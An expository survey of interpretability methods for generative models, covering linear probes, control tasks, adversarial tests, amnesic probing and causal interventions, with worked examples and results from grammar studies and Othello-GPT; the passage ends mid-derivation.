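# Combining probes, adversarial tests and causal interventions to study what generative models represent

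## What probes, adversarial tests and interventions each ask

Generative models are neural networks that produce text, images or video. They compute many intermediate values, called activations, while turning a prompt into an output, and interpretability researchers study what these activations represent. One of their most common tools is the probe, a small, usually linear model that they train to predict a concept from a larger model's activations while keeping the larger model's weights fixed. The concept might be whether a statement is true, whether a noun is plural, or how far away an object is in a partly generated image. If the probe predicts the concept well on examples it wasn't trained on, the concept is *decodable* from the activations.

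The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. The networks it studied were image classifiers, not generative models. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, finds the same idea in two 2015 studies of what word vectors encode.

Researchers who report a successful probe often conclude that the model "represents" the concept. That conclusion runs together three questions:

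1. Can one read the concept from the activations?
2. Is it this concept that the probe reads, and not another one that usually goes along with it?
3. Does the model use the concept when it produces its output?

Roughly, probes address the first question, adversarial tests the second and interventions the third. These roles are not fully separate, because any error in a probe carries over to an intervention based on it.

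### Activations in a language model and in an image generator

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

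$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens. The second term, from a small feed-forward network, transforms the information already in $h'_\ell$, the vector after attention has added its part. The activation $h_\ell$ is so far the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added up to that point. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

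A sentence of 20 tokens in a model with 32 layers yields 640 such vectors, and a probe usually reads only one per text, so the researcher has to choose a token and a layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use the last token of each text, at a layer slightly below the middle of the model. A probing result holds only for the chosen token and layer, so a probe that finds nothing at one layer might still succeed at another.

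Diffusion models make images differently. During training, noise goes onto a clean image in a known amount,

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon$$

where $z_0$ is the clean image in compressed form, $\varepsilon$ is random noise, and the two coefficients set the mixture at step $t$. The network learns to predict the noise from $z_t$, the step number and the text prompt. To generate, the model starts from pure noise, takes away some of what the network predicts to be noise, and repeats. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, used a model that does this in 28 steps. A separate decoder then expands the compressed result into pixels.

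Since the same network runs at every step, each activation here is identified by its layer, step and image patch. A 24-layer model that runs 28 steps over 1,024 patches computes nearly 700,000 activation vectors for one picture. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, found that a linear formula predicts much of an activation from the one at a neighbouring step, so if a probe works at step 9, its success at step 10 adds little evidence. Probing each patch can also produce a spatial map, which has no real equivalent in language models. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, predicted depth separately at each location and enlarged the grid of predictions to the size of the picture to make a full depth map.

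### Training and scoring a linear probe

Suppose the concept is truth. The researcher collects, say, 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, runs the model on each, and stores the activation $h$ from the chosen layer and token. The researcher then trains the probe using only these vectors and their labels, $y = 1$ for true and $y = 0$ for false.

A logistic probe turns each vector into a probability:

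$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Here $w^\top h$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h$, with one weight per coordinate, and $b$ is an offset. Training picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

which punishes confident mistakes most. Alain and Bengio used the version for many classes, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b)$, and pointed out two convenient properties. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. And nothing flows back from the probe into the model, so the measurement leaves the model as it was.

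The other common method needs no training at all. Take the average activation of each class and subtract:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \mu_k = \text{mean of } h \text{ over examples with } y = k$$

The score of a new activation is then $\Delta\mu^\top h$. As Sadeghi and Becker note, the mean difference ignores how widely activations scatter within each class. A logistic probe can put less weight on a coordinate where true and false statements differ on average but overlap heavily, so the two methods can produce different vectors from the same data. Either vector is a *direction* in activation space, and a researcher can use it to score a concept or push activations along it.

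Held-out examples matter because, when the vectors have more coordinates than there are training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of those examples perfectly, including a random one. Control tasks train the same probe on random labels to measure how much of a score is due to the probe itself. Low accuracy may mean that the information is absent or, as Barez and colleagues point out, only that the probe was too simple to extract it.

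The usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.1, there are six true–false pairs. The true statement scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. At 0, the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round, so its scores still separate true statements from false ones, but in reverse. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on the cut-off between "true" and "false".

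An AUROC of 1.000 shows that a linear score perfectly separates two sets of inputs. Two sets of prompts can differ in several ways at once, and the AUROC would be the same whichever difference the score relied on. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) therefore reads too much into this result when it concludes that the model's internal state already encodes the distinction between two conditions without ambiguity.

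### Tests built to make the claim fail

A *confounder* is a second property that correlates with the target concept in the training data, so that a probe may track it instead. Truth has many confounders. For example, a model that has learned to answer honestly will usually assign true continuations a higher probability than false ones, so a probe trained on true and false statements could measure how probable a sentence is. An *adversarial test* is a test that someone builds, or searches for, to make a claim fail. Three forms matter for probing.

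**Data in which concept and confounder come apart.** von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, suspected that published truth and lie probes follow obedience to instructions. They built a dataset in which the two conflict. The model gets a question such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer as "[11]", which follows it. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, every earlier probe but one scored below 0.5, and four scored below 0.1. (The exception was a probe whose sign its makers had already reversed.)

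Such data can include every combination of concept and confounder equally often or, as here, make the confounder always point to the wrong label. A probe that reads only the confounder scores at chance on the balanced set, just like a probe that reads nothing. On the opposed set, its accuracy falls towards 0, which reveals its reliance on the confounder. Both designs require somebody to think of the confounder first.

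**A search for failing inputs** doesn't require anyone to name a confounder. A person or program starts with an input whose label is known and changes it in ways that preserve the label, for instance by rewording a true statement. They keep the changes that push the probe's score in the wrong direction and build on them until the probe gets the answer wrong or the search reaches its limit. Red-teaming, in which people look for prompts that make a model misbehave, applies the same procedure to outputs. One genuine failure is enough to show that the score and the concept are different things, but an unsuccessful search shows much less because a longer one might have succeeded. A search can also produce text so odd that its activations resemble nothing in the probe's training set. A failure on such text is evidence that the probe is brittle, but it may not point to any particular confounder.

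**Hard behavioural tests** examine the model itself, without a probe. Suppose a probe can read the sum of two numbers from a model's activations, and someone concludes that the model contains a procedure for addition. If so, the model should correctly answer long, unusual sums that its training text is unlikely to have contained. If it gets them wrong, the probe may have found memorised answers to common sums. Harder test sets have similarly weakened claims about word vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites GloVe, a set of word vectors with a reported 75% accuracy on analogies of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", which are answered by adding and subtracting vectors. Its accuracy fell below 30% on a larger collection of analogies.

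Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. The tests also do not show which representation a model relies on, so a model that passes might be using the one the probe found or a different one.

### Removal, replacement and steering

None of these tests changes the activations. Belinkov points out that the model and the probe are trained separately, and that the model's own task plays no further role once the researcher has extracted the activations. A property can remain in the activations from earlier processing even if no later layer uses it.

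An *intervention* closes the gap by changing activations during a run and measuring what happens to the output. Let $w$ be a direction, for example the weights of a probe. *Removal* deletes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

Afterwards $w^\top \tilde h = 0$ for every input, so this probe can no longer detect the concept. A new probe might still detect it along another direction, which is why nullspace projection repeats the fitting and deleting many times.

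*Replacement* takes the missing part from a second input. Let $h'$ be the activation at the same place for an input that differs in the concept, say a false statement where the first was true:

$$\tilde h = h + \frac{w^\top (h' - h)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

The activation now has the second input's value along $w$ and keeps everything else from the first. If the output moves towards what the second input would have produced, the swapped part was enough to move it. Some experimenters swap the entire activation, which is simpler but also carries over every other difference between the two inputs. Chen and colleagues chose the label they wanted and adjusted the activation little by little until the probe predicted it, so they needed no second input.

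*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction while the model generates:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is often the mean difference, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The relative size of the push from a given $\alpha$ can vary greatly between models because their activations differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker measured the average variance of an activation coordinate within a class at about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. Their steering formula makes the push a fixed fraction of the length of $h$, so its relative size is the same in both. A strong enough push along almost any direction will still change the output, so a steering result needs to be compared with a baseline, such as an equally strong push in a random direction.

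The three operations support different conclusions. If removal damages the model's performance, something along $w$ was contributing to it. Barez and colleagues caution that if removal has no effect, the model may still be using the concept, because other directions or pathways can hold a copy. Successful steering shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the model relies on it in ordinary operation, because the added vector may act through a pathway that unmodified activations never use. Lee and colleagues likewise list "a linear probe can measure this concept" and "an added vector can modify it" as separate claims, each needing its own evidence.

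### A worked example: compliance and truth

An invented model can illustrate the three questions. Its activation has two coordinates, $h = (c, t)$. The first, $c$, is $+1$ if an answer complies with the formatting instruction and $-1$ otherwise. The second, $t$, is $+1$ if the answer is true and $-1$ if it is false. The rest of the model computes one number, $3c$, and writes "Done" next if it is positive or "Let me redo that" if it is negative. The activation therefore encodes whether the answer is true, but $t$ has no effect on what the model writes.

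In ordinary data, good answers are both true and well formatted and bad answers are neither, so $c = t$ throughout. Suppose a researcher trains a "truth" probe that happens to read the first coordinate. It classifies every answer correctly, but so would a probe that reads the second coordinate, and more ordinary data would not distinguish them.

When $c = -t$, true answers are in the wrong format and false answers are in the right one. The probe that reads $c$ labels every true answer false and every false answer true, so its accuracy is 0% and its AUROC is 0. The probe that reads $t$ still classifies every answer correctly. The model writes "Done" after false answers, which is a clue to what each coordinate does, but only an intervention can show the effect of each one by itself. Flipping $t$ leaves the output at $3c$, while flipping $c$ changes it from 3 to $-3$ or from $-3$ to 3.

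| | Accuracy when $c = t$ | Accuracy when $c = -t$ | Output after removing the coordinate | Output after adding $\alpha$ to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads $c$ | 100% | 0% | 0 | $3c + 3\alpha$ |
| Probe that reads $t$ | 100% | 100% | $3c$ (no change) | $3c$ (no change) |

So truth is decodable, the second probe really does read it, and the model does not use it.

The order of the steps matters. Suppose the researcher skips the reversed data and goes straight from the first probe to steering. Pushing along the direction labeled "truth" changes the output, removing the direction eliminates the output, and replacing it gives a consistent result. All three interventions are sound, but together they lead the researcher to the false conclusion that the model acts on truth. More interventions along the same direction would only make the researcher more confident in that conclusion.

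With the coordinates as given, the class means are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, so a mean-difference probe has the direction $(2,2)$ and weighs compliance and truth equally. It gives every answer in the reversed data a score of 0, so its AUROC is 0.5. But real activations need not store two concepts at the same scale. If the scale of compliance is five times that of truth, so that $h = (5c, t)$, the mean difference on ordinary data becomes $(10, 2)$ and the probe mostly follows $c$. On the reversed data, a true answer then has the activation $(-5, 1)$ and scores $-48$, while a false one scores $+48$, so the probe's ranking is completely inverted. A logistic probe does no better. Sadeghi and Becker note that on separable classes with few examples, such a probe tends towards the direction with the widest margin as its penalty on large weights vanishes. Since all the examples here lie at two points,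 that direction runs along the line joining them, which is also the direction of the mean difference.

Training on all four combinations of $c$ and $t$ in equal numbers fixes the problem in this small example. Compliance then averages out within each class, so the class means are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the mean difference is $(0,2)$. Projecting onto that direction measures only truth, and steering along it does not change the output.

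## Grammatical categories in language models

Researchers studying grammar were the first to find that a probe can detect a concept in a model without the model using it. Linguists had already labelled large collections of text with parts of speech, grammatical number and sentence structure, and these labels could be used to train probes. Most of the work dates from 2018 to 2024, which is old for this field, and much of it concerns models unlike today's text generators. BERT, the most studied of them, predicts a blanked-out word from the rest of the sentence instead of writing text from left to right. The methods have carried over to generative models, but the numerical results may not hold for them.

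### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy, say 97% at identifying parts of speech, reflects what the model represents and how much reflects what the probe itself learns. They studied ELMo, a network that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Because "walk" is often a verb, a probe that can recognise the word from its vector can memorise that label and score well even if the vector contains no grammatical information.

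A control task measures how well the probe can memorise a tag for each word. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, the researcher draws one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and gives that tag to every occurrence of the word. For example, "dog" might be tagged as a conjunction wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, the probe can only predict them by identifying the word and memorising its tag. *Probe selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

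| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.1 |

Hewitt and Liang print 4.2 for the last figure, presumably calculated from unrounded accuracies. Adding hidden layers raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on real grammar and by more than 20 points on the random control task. On a harder task, predicting which word each word grammatically depends on, the probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0 on the control version and 92.3 on the real one. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 helped with parts of speech, lowering control accuracy to 80.6 while real accuracy stayed at 97.2. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably help.

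*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word a single fixed tag, whereas a word like "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The best possible model of the control task is a lookup table, which makes the control task a strange comparison for a task where context matters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a more direct problem. It found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a model with random weights, but accuracy would have stayed the same if it depended only on the probe. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe memorises well or that the activations make words easy to identify.

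Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers fits this second reading. Their linear probe scored 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would make raw accuracy a poor guide to which layer represents grammar better.

Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset, again by assigning a random tag to each distinct word. The method needs only a word list and a set of tags, so it is easy to apply to languages other than English.

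### Correcting the number of a subject

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) edited activations to try to determine whether a model uses the information it encodes, a year before control tasks appeared. Their model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and stores its memory of earlier words in a vector. Unlike BERT, it predicts each word from the words before it, so it counts as a generative model.

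In English, a present-tense verb agrees in number with its subject, but other nouns can come between them. In "The key to the old cabinets is rusty", the subject is singular but the noun nearest the verb is plural. The test set contained 41 natural sentences with at least three words between subject and verb, and nine nonsense variants of each, made by substituting random words of the same grammatical type. The model passed a sentence if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. It passed 78.1% of the natural sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

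Probes trained to distinguish singular from plural predicted grammatical number from the upper layer's memory with 91% accuracy on sentences the model got right and 65% on those it got wrong. Accuracy already differed at the subject, before any distracting noun had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore paused the model just after the subject, measured how far the probe's prediction was from the correct number, and moved the activations slightly in the direction that reduced this error. They then let the model process the rest of the sentence as usual.

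Accuracy rose to 85.4% on the natural sentences and 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The gain on natural sentences is only about three out of 41. The gain on nonsense sentences is about 18 out of 369 and is more reliable, though all 369 derive from the same 41 originals.

The edit used the correct answer for every sentence, so it did not amount to a better language model. It did show that information a probe reads at the subject can affect the choice of a verb several words later. The effect also persisted, with probes becoming more accurate at later words even on parts of the network that nobody had edited directly. Giulianelli and colleagues report no random edit of the same size for comparison, but this matters less than usual because a random edit would not be expected to favour the correct verb. Other researchers later used the same kind of edit to change the board position represented inside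 a model trained on game moves.

### Amnesic probing

Deleting a property tests something different, namely whether the model gets worse without it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property, say part of speech, from the activations.
2. Project out the directions the probe uses. A probe has one weight vector per class, so with 12 parts of speech, each round removes 12 directions.
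3. Train a new probe on what remains and project again. Stop when a new probe does no better (to within a point) than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the cleaned activations to the layer that predicts words and measure the loss of accuracy.

The first three steps are called *iterative nullspace projection*, or INLP. If $R_i$ is the projection onto the directions found in round $i$, the cleaned activation after $k$ rounds is

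$$\tilde h = (I - R_1 - R_2 - \dots - R_k)\,h$$

As a baseline, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They counted a property as used only if INLP lowered performance more than random removal did. In a further control, they gave the correct label back to the model and retrained the later layers. If performance recovered, the missing property could account for the loss.

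The table below gives their results for words that BERT could see in its input. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of them correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after INLP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label (a word's role in the sentence) | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 44.2 |
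| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 27.7 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 9.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 | −0.5 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 | −0.5 |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase from BERT's representations with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties they tested, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in performance after removing the property with INLP was about 0.09 in size, with a p-value of 0.87. (The paper prints 8.5, which must be a percentage.) They concluded that a high probe score does not imply that the model uses the property later on.

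The conclusion is logically right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, and removing 738 random directions already lowers accuracy to 12%. Dependency labels look like the most important property mainly because INLP removed nearly everything. Ranking the properties by the last column instead gives a correlation with probe accuracy of about 0.58, but with only six data points, the true correlation could be zero or strong.

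Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the target word blanked out, as in BERT's training. Dependency labels then failed the method's own test, because accuracy was 4.67% after both INLP and random removal. Coarse part of speech passed, with accuracy falling from 57.0% to 33.3% after INLP but only to 54.6% after random removal. The loss was mostly on small grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences they inspected, the model's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" and from "of" to "say". This pattern is better evidence than the overall loss that BERT uses part of speech, since it is roughly what one would expect if the model no longer had information about which kind of word belonged in the blank.

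The deletions also seemed incomplete. When coarse part of speech was removed from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it and lost only 6 to 13 points. INLP removes what a linear probe can find, but later layers are nonlinear and can rebuild a property from the information that remains.

### A case where the answer is known

Nobody knows independently whether BERT needs phrase boundaries, so amnesic probing's result for them can't be checked. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) uses a task where two known features determine the answer. Its models, versions of BERT and the related RoBERTa, classify whether one sentence follows from another and do not generate text.

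Each example replaces a noun phrase with a more general, more specific or unrelated one. For instance, "I saw a dog" implies "I saw an animal", but "I did not see a dog" does not imply "I did not see an animal". The relation between the two phrases and the direction of inference that the context permits (its *monotonicity*) together determine the correct answer. The two features vary independently in the dataset.

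The two best models answered about 80% of the examples correctly, and probes could read both features from the vector that feeds the final classifier. INLP then brought the probes down towards guessing. The models' accuracy hardly moved:

| Removed by INLP | Change in accuracy, model A | Change in accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | +0.06 | +0.11 |
| Monotonicity | −0.09 | 0 |
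| Both together | +0.32 | −1.67 |
| The correct answer itself | −1.57 | −16.53 |

The amnesic argument implies that the models use neither of the two features that determine the answer. They might use some other clue, but Rozanova and colleagues think it unlikely that a model would represent both features so clearly and rely on something else. The last row is even harder to explain away, because a model that still gets 78% of the answers right after the answer has been "removed" has clearly not lost it.

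Rozanova and colleagues attribute this to the small number of directions removed. For a feature with two or three classes, each round removes only a few directions, and the vector may hold many redundant copies of the feature. The same problem may also affect the result for phrase boundaries in BERT, where the feature also had two classes and only 22 to 36 directions were removed.

Rozanova and colleagues say the layer that reads the vector is linear, which would make it more or less a linear probe. In model A, that layer still found the answer 78% of the time after INLP, when the trained probe's accuracy had fallen to about 41%. Either the layer is not really linear, or the trained probe missed information that a linear layer could find. In the second case, INLP's stopping rule is unreliable even for detecting linearly readable information.

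The random controls were also unreliable. Keeping as few as three random directions sometimes preserved the model's full accuracy and sometimes destroyed it, so a single random draw can support either conclusion. Rozanova and colleagues propose the opposite operation, *mnestic probing*, which keeps only the directions INLP found and deletes the rest. As they added directions for the phrase relation or for both features combined, accuracy rose steadily and faster than with random directions. For monotonicity alone, the advantage over random directions was too small to be conclusive. Accuracy is bound to rise as more of the vector is restored, so the argument depends entirely on the comparison with random directions.

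### Interventions from adversarial perturbations

INLP and its relatives assume that a property lies along straight directions. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, dropped that assumption by borrowing from attacks on image classifiers, in which a tiny calculated change to the pixels makes the classifier see a different object. They attack a probe instead. The probe $g$ can have hidden layers, as long as one can compute its gradient. To make it read a new value $z'$, the simplest attack moves every coordinate of the activation by a small amount $\epsilon$:

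$$\tilde h = h - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_h\, \mathcal{L}(g(h), z')\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probe's error if $z'$ were the correct label. This one-step attack is called FGSM, and a variant called PGD takes many smaller steps. The model then continues from $\tilde h$. Like the LSTM experiment, this is a form of replacement, but the limit on $\epsilon$ keeps the activation from wandering far from where it started.

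Davies and colleagues used these edits in a framework called CALM, which tests whether a model's answers depend only on the right property. They tested BERT and RoBERTa on 14 relations of word meaning, which are not strictly grammatical categories. One task is to fill the blank in "A laser is a ___ which creates coherent light" with a more general term, such as "device". Here, an ideal model would change its answer after an edit to the "is a kind of" relation, but not after an edit to any of the other 13. The competence score measures agreement with this ideal, averaged over the model's top one to ten predictions.

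The two models had nearly the same average accuracy (0.310 and 0.309), but BERT had a competence of 0.381 and RoBERTa 0.334. Across tasks, the difference in competence between the models correlated with the difference in accuracy, though the rank correlation of 0.508 fell just short of conventional significance (p = 0.064).

Davies and colleagues use a baseline of 1/14, or about 0.07, which is what a model would score if its answer changed after every edit. By the same counting, a model whose answers never changed would agree with the ideal on 13 of the 14 edits, so an edit too weak to have any effect could make a model look competent. The attack technique was also invented to fool classifiers, so an attack may have fooled the probe without changing the property, and it is hard to tell from these scores which happened.

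### Completeness and intervention selectivity

To find out, one has to evaluate the edit itself. Elazar and colleagues had said that a perfect removal would eliminate the property entirely and leave everything else unchanged. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) turned these two criteria into scores. They train separate *validation probes*, which are not used to make the edit, and apply them to the activation before and after it.

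*Completeness* compares what the validation probe reads after the edit with what it ought to read. For replacement,

$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat P, P^*)$$

where $\hat P$ holds the validation probe's probabilities, $P^*$ is the target (for example "plural" with certainty) and $\delta$ is the total variation distance between them. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For removal, the target is an even split between the possible values, and a rescaling makes certainty about one value count as 0. *Intervention selectivity* is 1 minus the rescaled change in the validation probe's reading of a property that the edit was supposed to leave alone. It has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's probe selectivity except the name. *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and intervention selectivity $S$, $2CS/(C+S)$, which is low if either of them is low.

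The test case was again subject–verb agreement, this time in BERT. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the model should prefer "locks" to "lock", and it got such choices right 98.6% of the time. The edits were meant to change the represented grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without changing that of the noun just before the blank ("keys"). Canby and colleagues trained the validation probes on data in which the two nouns' numbers were independent. They trained the probes that guided the edits on data that kept the natural correlation between the two, because researchers usually can't remove every such correlation.

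They compared six methods. RLACE is a removal method that searches for the best subspace to delete. AlterRep takes the probes that INLP trained and, instead of deleting their directions, pushes the activation to the other side of each probe's boundary. AutoAttack combines several gradient attacks. In BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable strength, the scores were:

| Method | Kind | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
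|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient attacks do more than fool their own probe, since an independent probe mostly detects the new number too, but they also disturb the other noun's number a good deal. INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83% on average.

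The contrast between INLP and AlterRep is striking because both use the same probes. Canby and colleagues suggest an explanation that they have not tested directly. Replacing singular with plural produces an activation like the one for "the boys with the keys". Removing number produces an activation for a noun that is neither singular nor plural, which English does not have. The validation probe was not trained on such activations and may classify them confidently without good grounds. If so, part of removal's bad score comes from the probe. The method would still be flawed, because the rest of BERT was not trained on such activations either, and its behaviour would be just as hard to interpret.

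Replacement also had the clearest effect on behaviour. With AlterRep at most strengths, BERT's accuracy fell from 98.6% to nearly zero, so it chose the wrong verb form almost every time. This is strong evidence that the edited directions control the verb, but weaker evidence that they represent the *subject*. In grammatical English the subject and its verb always have the same number, and all the edits took place at the blank where the verb belongs. By the last layer, a probe for the subject's number at that position could just as well be detecting which verb form BERT is about to choose. The only other property in the test, the other noun's number, can't distinguish between these two explanations.

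No method was reliable in every layer. The gradient methods scored highest in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the removal methods scored lowest in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest this may be because BERT encodes number less linearly in its early layers than towards the end, where a single layer has to turn the activation into a word. Whatever the reason, a linear edit that works perfectly in the last layer may have much less effect in the middle of the same network.

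## Board positions and street maps in sequence models

Results about board games are easier to check than those about grammar in BERT, because the rules determine the position after every move and which moves are legal next. A researcher who edits a model's internal representation of the position can therefore calculate exactly how the model's predictions should change. Street maps have the same advantage. Most of the models in this section are small transformers trained only on sequences of moves or directions, and they never receive a board or map as input.

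### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows directly which squares are full, but finding each disc's current colour requires applying the rules.

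In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares is one token, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4. On new games, the model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

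To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the model's error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a lookup table could not have done this, because it would have had no entries for the missing games. The test is stronger evidence against stored move sequences than against stored positions, since a different order of moves can sometimes lead to the same board.

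The probes had to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, not much below the 26.7% for a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, against 25.4% for the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but nonlinearly.

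In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe how such a result could mislead. If the activations store only the list of moves, a probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and work out the board by itself. The random network is a partial check because it also preserves some information about the moves, but a trained network might store the same list in a form that is easier for the probe to read.

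### Flipping a square

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses the board by changing it, with the same kind of edit that Giulianelli and colleagues had applied to the number of a subject. To turn a white disc on E6 black, for example, they moved the activation $x$ towards a board $B'$ that differed only in that disc:

$$x' = x - \alpha \,\frac{\partial\, \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

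Here $p(x)$ is the board the probe decodes, $\mathcal{L}$ is its error against $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. This time the target was deliberately false, so a successful edit would make the model's predictions wrong for the real game.

A single edit tended not to last, because later layers also use unedited activations from earlier moves. In one example, the next layer restored the original colour. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activation for the most recent move at the fourth layer and every layer after it.

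If the altered board had $N$ legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the model's $N$ most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Each wrong choice therefore counts as two errors. Scored against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it, which is about one wrong move for every 17 boards.

Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach. Editing the activations reduced the average number of errors from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game contains these positions, so the model can't have been recalling what people play there. The result is also fairly good evidence against the worry about the probe. If the activations held only a list of moves, the edit would have had to change that list into another one, but no list of legal moves produces these boards.

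### "Mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white

A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes could read the board from the same model almost perfectly. They changed only the labels, training the probe to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy at the best layer was 99.6%, compared with 75% for the linear probes they trained on black and white.

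A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "theirs", and let $p$ be $+1$ on black's turns and $-1$ on white's. The colour of a disc is then

$$c = m \cdot p$$

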